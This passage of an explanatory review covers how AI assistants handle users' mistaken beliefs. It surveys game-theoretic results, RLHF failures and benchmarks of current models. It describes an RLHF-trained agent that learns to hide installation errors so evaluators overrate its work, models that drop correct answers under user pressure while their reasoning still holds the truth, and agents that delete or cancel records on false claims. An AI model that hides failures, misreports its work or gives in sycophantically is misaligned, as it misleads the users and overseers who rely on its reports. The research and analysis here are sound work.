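These examples appear to conflict with the rule that a single rational decision-maker never expects to lose by getting free information, but the list of versions fits the rule once we consider the assistant's whole policy. If the assistant deleted versions at random, the user would know less. But it deletes the incompatible ones, so she learns something from the shorter list that she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish between interference by a single action and interference by a policy. Deleting the incompatible versions is interference only at the level of the action, and they prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level.

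The other two examples involve interference in both senses, but they fall outside the rule because it concerns someone who makes the best possible use of information. The cluster user doesn't use her choice to signal what she wants, and the user with the manual makes random errors.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception. Someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, even if interference leaves her less certain. But few users know an assistant's policy that well. A cluster user who trusts the display will believe that a graphics machine is available when none is, and she will have been misled by an assistant that shares her goals. A policy-aligned assistant would show her false displays for that purpose only if she would approve of it doing so.

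### Does a better-informed person get to decide?

An assistant that knows something the person doesn't may also have reason not to wait for the person's decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) change the off-switch game so that the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. They find that the assistant may then act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

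In one example, a user wants to delete some files. The assistant knows whether its code was written for the old or the new version of her operating system, but only she knows which version she has. Old code merely fails on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask before running new code. If it asks, she can infer that the code is new and refuse if her system is old.

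If one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can safely make the decision. Garber and colleagues construct cases where each player knows something the other doesn't, and giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less often. Giving the assistant less information or letting it send a few more messages can have the same effect. If both play optimally, extra information or communication never lowers their shared payoff, but it may let them reach a better result through a plan in which the assistant asks less.

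The payoff can fall if the person ignores what the assistant's decision to wait reveals, and the assistant may then prefer her to know less. These results cover a single decision with free human feedback, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Still, the results show that correcting someone's beliefs does not guarantee that an assistant will leave the decision to her.

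### When training rewards looking good

In all these games, the assistant maximises the person's real payoff. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, developers instead ask evaluators to compare pairs of outputs, fit a reward function to their answers, and train the system to maximise that function. If the evaluators misunderstand what they are judging, the system learns to produce whatever they mistake for good work.

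In an early example, a robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball won approval when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré take this case from a 2017 report by Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the hand grasps the ball in 60% of attempts and wins approval only when it succeeds, while holding the hand in front of the ball wins approval 80% of the time. Training on approval will then favour holding the hand in front of the ball, although every evaluator wants it to grasp the ball.

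Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of this problem. Let G be the real value of what the system did and G_obs the value an evaluator expects, given what they saw and what they believe. Two kinds of error are possible:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

RLHF selects the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation and average G_obs are both higher than those of the policy with the highest average G. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation and average G are both lower than those of that best policy. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

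Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs CUDA and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −4 and a hidden failure −8, and that installation works half the time. The evaluator sees only a log, which doesn't mention CUDA if the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability q = 0.1 to a hidden failure, and so values the log at −8 × 0.1 = −0.8.

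| What the agent does | Average real value | Average value the evaluator expects | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Installs it and hides errors | −1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The agent learns to hide errors, although this is the worst of the three policies. In the assistance game with the same task, the assistant turns logging on because the user needs to know about failures before running her experiment. The two systems behave differently because they maximise different things.

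A more suspicious evaluator solves only part of the problem. If q is above 0.5, hiding errors no longer looks better than showing them. But suppose q is 0.9 and installation works only 30% of the time. Skipping it is the best choice, worth 0, but the evaluator estimates its value at −7.2. Installing it with visible errors is worth −1, which the evaluator estimates correctly, so the agent learns to attempt installations it should skip. This is overjustification, since the agent accepts a worse result to avoid seeming worse than it is. Lang and colleagues compare it to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

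They prove that whenever RLHF settles on a policy that isn't actually the best, that policy must show at least one of the two failures when compared with any truly best policy that RLHF would not have chosen. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observations.

Evaluators who know the agent's exact policy and reason perfectly about its effects are an exception. In the example, such an evaluator would know that a silent log from an error-hiding agent always means failure, so q would be 1 and they would value the policy at −1, its real value. Lang and colleagues consider this much knowledge unrealistic, but the exception helps to separate RLHF from policy alignment. Both rely on the person's beliefs. Policy alignment depends on whether the person would want the assistant to hide errors, while RLHF depends on how the log looks to them once the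 errors are hidden, so someone could reject the policy and still approve of the log.

### Misjudging what the trained agent will be able to do

Evaluators who see everything correctly can still have false beliefs about what an agent will do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car stays on it and −100 if it goes over the edge, while the long road is worth 6. An evaluator who expects perfect driving prefers the short road. But if the trained car goes over the edge 5% of the time, the short road is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. The long road is better whenever the risk is above about 3.6%.

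This resembles the mistake of the tea drinker who thought a robot could climb ladders. The labeller wants a quick and safe journey, but the short road they prefer provides one only if the car has abilities it lacks. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that labellers should judge behaviour by what the best agent that training could produce would do, rather than a perfect agent. Under simplifying assumptions, including noiseless preferences and an agent that follows all of them, they prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the trained agent's expected total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 20δ when γ is 0.95.

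The test used a grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent moved at random some of the time, and a simulated labeller assumed a rate for these random moves. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Labeller's assumption | No random moves in reality | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
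| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, but a more accurate assumption wasn't always better. When half the agent's moves were random, assuming 10% was worse than assuming none. Underrating the agent also did more harm here than overrating it. Assuming 50% random moves when there were none lowered the return by 4.45, while assuming none when half were random lowered it by 1.09.

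Dandekar and colleagues then studied whether such beliefs affect real people's preferences. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks. The researchers analysed 46 from each group, using only the answers people gave with extreme confidence.

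People who had seen the bad driving preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Those who saw the crashes also described the car's abilities less favourably, which suggests the video changed their beliefs about it. But seeing a crash might also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of the car. The researchers didn't train a car on these preferences, so the study doesn't measure how much such beliefs would harm a car's driving.

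### What might help

The simplest remedy is to give evaluators more accurate beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling them about an agent's known limitations, or collecting preferences in rounds and showing them the latest version of the agent before each one. They haven't tested whether either method produces a better agent.

Developers could also model what evaluators believe and correct for it, as Lang and Forré propose. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator, giving the training method the evaluator's exact beliefs. In four versions of their installation tasks, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't fully determine the evaluator's values.

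In the fourth version, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide a failure, so whether the evaluator values those two kinds of success differently can't be inferred from their choices. Some reward functions that fit the feedback perfectly can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. Lang and colleagues suggest that an agent could act conservatively when several reward functions fit, which would use the reasoning behind worst-case policies. They prove that if only one fits, sufficiently small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

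Two further proposals would give evaluators more information. Developers could pay for a full inspection of some of the system's work and rely on cheaper, partial views for the rest. Evaluators could also question the system about what it did, much as an assistant under expectation alignment questions the person. However, Lang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to make sure the answers reflect what the system has learned.

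The problem also occurs outside toy tasks. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people with limited time or skill to check answers and programs into overrating the models' work. By contrast, Lang and colleagues' test of belief correction used two small installation tasks and no human evaluators.

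## What current language models do with requests that rest on a mistake

An assistant that serves a person's actual preferences has to notice a false belief before it can allow for it, and one that aims for the outcomes the person expected has to notice the conflict before it can ask about it. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out what a user wrongly believes and use this to help.

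In their account of a mistaken request, the task has a real state, s\*, and the user sees only part of it, an observation o. The user interprets o through a profile, which includes their expertise and habits, and forms a belief b that leads to a request g. A *belief-reality mismatch* exists when an assumption in b that matters to the task is inconsistent with s\*.

Suppose a programmer's Python program fails with an error about a missing module. They don't know which Python environment the program is using, so they conclude that the package isn't installed and ask the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but in a different environment. Reinstalling it where it already is won't fix the error. A useful assistant checks which environment is active and switches to the one with the package.

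Ruan and colleagues describe the inference as

P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) · P(b | o, g)

where τ is the record of the session so far. This is Bayes' rule again, with the user's belief as the unknown. The formula only describes the task, though. The models they tested read a description of the situation and wrote an answer.

### Telling a model to think about the user's beliefs

The benchmark has 390 test cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about culture. In one of the culture cases, a Western home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were concentrated stock. InternLM, an open-weight model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the mixture bind. GPT-5 explained the misunderstanding and suggested a better way to prepare the paste.

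Ruan and colleagues used two settings. In the separate setting, they asked the model for the user's belief, the user's profile and a solution in independent requests, so the request for a solution didn't mention beliefs. In the guided setting, they used a single prompt to ask the model to infer the belief and profile and use them in its solution. The score is the percentage of checklist items that the solution covers. The table shows averages across the four subjects, calculated from the published scores. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September.

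| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

Guidance raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average by 13.04 points, the largest gain of any model. The model scored only 26.0 when asked to reason step by step without any mention of the user's beliefs, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement. Solutions generally improved when the researchers supplied the user's true belief and profile, and got worse when they supplied those of a different user.

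History helped even more than guidance. It shows what the user did and saw over ten turns, often including the evidence the model needs, so some of the low scores without history may reflect missing information rather than a failure to reason about the user. For example, a missing package is a reasonable guess when the only evidence is that Python can't find a module.

The benchmark also has no cases in which the user is correct, so a model that always suspected a mistake would never lose points for a false alarm. In the tank example, such a model would press the right switch even for a user who knows the wiring and wants the tank drained. The guided prompt may encourage this suspicion because it suggests that the user's beliefs matter.

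Language models also did most of the work of building and marking the test. They wrote the users' beliefs, requests and session histories, checked the results and drew up the checklists. Qwen3.8-27B then marked the answers, including its own. Human experts agreed with its marks about 83% to 87% of the time on a sample of 300, so the marking seems reasonably reliable. That agreement doesn't show that real users make these mistakes or leave such clear evidence of them.

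### A hundred coding sessions

To study real users, Ruan and colleagues used SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. They removed conversations that mostly followed a template, then sampled 100 with more than eight turns. Experienced software engineers judged whether each opening instruction was enough to complete the task correctly.

The engineers found that 53 instructions were complete and correct, 24 were incomplete, 14 were incorrect and 9 were both. So about half of the 47% counted as flawed left something out but didn't ask for anything wrong. The engineers traced 25 of the 47 flawed instructions to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences, experience or expertise. They thought the other 5 had nothing to do with the user's state of mind.

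Following the instruction literally would not have completed the task in any of the 47 cases. The agents still followed it literally in 22 of them. In 16 others, they asked for clarification but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem. They recognised the gap between the instruction and what the task required, and acted on it, in only 9 cases (19.1%).

The 16 requests for clarification, like "which switch?" in the tank example, do not clear up the user's confusion. Counting how often an agent asks questions would therefore overstate how well it deals with mistakes.

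The sample is small, so even if these sessions are typical of longer ones, a standard calculation gives a wide range for the agents' success rate, from about 10% to 33%. Short sessions may also contain fewer flawed instructions, since a user whose first instruction works has less reason to keep talking.

### When a record contradicts the user

An agent with access to files or a database can sometimes check a user's belief directly. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", where the folder's record shows it contains one item.

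They call a user's claim settled if it is true in every situation that fits what the agent has observed, refuted if it is true in none of them, and otherwise open. Under their standard, the agent may act if every claim behind the request is settled or the user has resolved the doubt. It may also act if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. Unlike the calculation for the tank, this standard requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a mistake is.

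Zhao and colleagues tested 31 older agents on 16 tasks of this kind. When the user's claim was true, 27 of them acted reliably, in 95% of runs on average. When a count in the record contradicted the claim, those 27 still acted in 28% of runs. When the user made no claim about the folder, they deleted it in 67% of runs, even though it contained an item. That isn't necessarily wrong, because a user who hasn't called the folder empty may know what it contains. But a user who assumes the folder is empty without saying so gets less protection than one who says it is.

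The agents did worse when the mistake concerned a record other than the one in front of them. In another set of tasks, a user asked them to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations matched. The table gives the share of runs in which 18 reliable agents acted anyway.

| What the user said | Search showed one record and a count of two | Search showed both records |
|---|---|---|
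| Only the request | 65% | 24% |
| Also claimed there was only one match | 78% | 33% |

A false claim about the folder made agents more careful, but one about the number of reservations made them less careful. Zhao and colleagues suggest that older agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking unless those records are in view.

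The newest models in the study did much better. In October 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second reservation when the count in the search results included it, and then cancelled neither. They also never acted on a false claim that a record was empty. But when the search returned only the first reservation and gave no sign of another, they cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs.

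Better reasoning alone can't solve that last problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read looks the same whether there is one match or two, the agent must act equally often in both cases before it asks a question. It could ask every time, but that would burden users whose requests were fine. Older agents showed a similar trade-off when the researchers told them to do only what the user's words authorised. Across all 36 agents, cancellations and similar actions after a count of two matches fell from 54% to 9%. Most agents also became at least 20 percentage points less likely to act when there was one match and nothing was wrong.

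A better search tool can help without this loss. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shoppers. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then changed the tool to require a street address before it returned an account. When the user knew the address and gave it truthfully, the agents never changed the wrong account and completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode.

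### Questions don't always help

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models could carry out a version of goal alignment, which infers a user's full goal from their plan. They gave each model the user's plan, the part of the goal the user had stated, and two versions of the planning problem, the actual one and the one the user believed in. The user held two to four false beliefs about the starting situation, so the plan worked only in the user's version. The model had to name every part of the goal.

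None of the models asked a question when the researchers asked them only for the goal. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that knew the goal answered them in the role of the user. The prompts in the two experiments used the same wording apart from the added answers. The table shows how often two open-weight models named the whole goal and nothing else.

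| Type of problem | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma 4 26B, with answers | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making and serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped both models with the blocks but made Qwen worse at everything else. One reason is that the models more often added goals the user didn't have when they asked questions. Qwen did this in 11% of its answers without questions and 36% with them, on average, and Gemma's figure rose from 17% to 33%.

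DeepSeek simulated the user, and its uneven answers make these results harder to interpret. Sometimes it listed the entire goal, so the model being tested had nothing left to infer. At other times, its answers contained false explanations or stated that there were no further goals. Mechergui and Sreedharan's own tests used exact answers and an algorithm to interpret them. When language models both answer the questions and interpret the answers, either step can go wrong, even after a good question.

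Real users might answer better or worse than DeepSeek did. The tests also used fairly small models, and many attempts at the harder problems ran out of time or space, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

### When to offer a correction

Sometimes a user makes a mistake without asking for anything that depends on it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) gave models a paragraph full of information, containing one false statement and no explicit request. The 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, received an average mark of 39.6% for correcting the error, which does not mean they corrected 39.6% of the errors. A typical response neither mentioned the false statement nor repeated it as true.

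In a separate test, simulated users left crucial information out of their questions. Models scored an average of 24.2% for asking about it, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%. These figures are at least a year old, but they show how much scores can change between model generations.

A good assistant also has to know when to leave a false belief alone. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated robot in a home. In its example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing while the mistake doesn't affect him, but bring him the apple from the fridge once he looks for it and can't find it.

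This rule avoids needless interruptions, but it covers only the current task. An assistant that expects David to need the apple later might do better to tell him now where it is, just as explaining the tank once can prevent repeated mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues connected several models to the simulator and measured how often each model intervened in time when the person needed help and how often it stayed silent when the person didn't. GPT-5.4 intervened in only 10.6% of the episodes that required it, stayed silent in 99.5% of those that didn't, and completed 3.8% of the tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, almost always stayed silent when it should have, but only because it did nothing in nearly 99% of all episodes.

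The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks those things are. It intervened when necessary in about 36% of episodes and completed 14.4% of the tasks, while still almost never interrupting without reason. Without these tables, it completed none of the tasks. This supports tracking a person's beliefs separately from the facts, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doing so, since MindClaw also used rules learned from earlier attempts.

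### Giving in to the user

A model may correct a user's mistake and then abandon the correction when the user objects. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth *sycophancy*. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured it over conversations of up to 25 turns.

Each conversation began with a question based on a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Another language model played the user, who never accepted a correction and made a new argument in each turn. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the tested model eventually asserted the false claim. The table includes conversations in which the model failed to give the correct fact at the start.

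| Model | Failed to give the fact at the start | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

Lack of knowledge explains few of these failures. Tang and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of models that exposed it, and found that it often still contained the correct position when the model gave in. This was true in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model and type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out.

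Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and a real user might accept the first explanation, so the five-turn figures are a better guide to ordinary conversations. However, they also come from a user who can't change their mind. A human checker agreed with the judge on 86% of a sample of these replies. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged its own conversations, which could have affected its score.

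How often models give sycophantic answers also depends on the type of pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used five kinds of user cue to test models that handle both text and images. In single exchanges, the rate of sycophantic answers ranged from 17.9% to 78.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini and from 14.4% to 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the cue.

When an assistant is trying to help a mistaken person, giving in is worse than silence, because the person keeps the false belief and now has the assistant's support for it. Policy alignment doesn't justify giving in either. A user who distrusts an assistant's knowledge may want it to act on the user's own beliefs, but few users would want it to claim to share them.

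Models can also make the opposite error, answering with what is true when asked what a user believes. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that includes such questions. Suppose a user says, "I believe the left switch fills the tank. Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, even if the switch drains the tank. According to *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), models often failed to acknowledge such beliefs when the claim was false, and checked the claim instead.

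That later paper tests 18 verbs in place of "believe", along with instructions that require, allow or forbid fact-checking. It finds that the phrasing affects how well models do. An assistant that made this error at the tank would misunderstand the order.

### What developers ask their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks its Claude models to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to pay attention to the goals behind them.

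These passages are closest to expectation alignment. A programmer who asks a model to reinstall a package expects the program to work afterwards, and a model that follows either document should look for a way to make it work. The passages also resemble serving actual preferences, but both documents limit how far a model should act on its own judgement.

The Model Spec says that if a conversation seems to be heading against the user's broader goals, the model should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. Anthropic's constitution also tells Claude to voice concerns when a course of action seems mistaken, and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. This deference is closer to policy alignment, because the user's own judgement prevails. If a user at the tank disbelieved the model's warning and insisted, the model would have reason to press left,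 whereas an assistant that served the user's actual preferences might still press right.

A model can respect a user's decision while disagreeing with the reason for it. The Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic's constitution sets a high standard of honesty, so a model could press left and still keep saying that this will drain the tank. However, the models in Tang and colleagues' test usually failed to hold such a position for 25 turns.

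Anthropic's constitution also suggests that Claude imagine many different people sending the same message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. For most requests, this means weighing the benefits to some senders against the harm from others, much like maximising expected utility. If the possible harm is severe enough, however, Claude should refuse even when only a tiny fraction of senders would cause it, which is closer to a worst-case policy. The constitution mainly applies this exercise to people who might misuse an answer, but it could also cover people who might misunderstand one, such as the child who doesn't know that a metal bowl can't go in the microwave.
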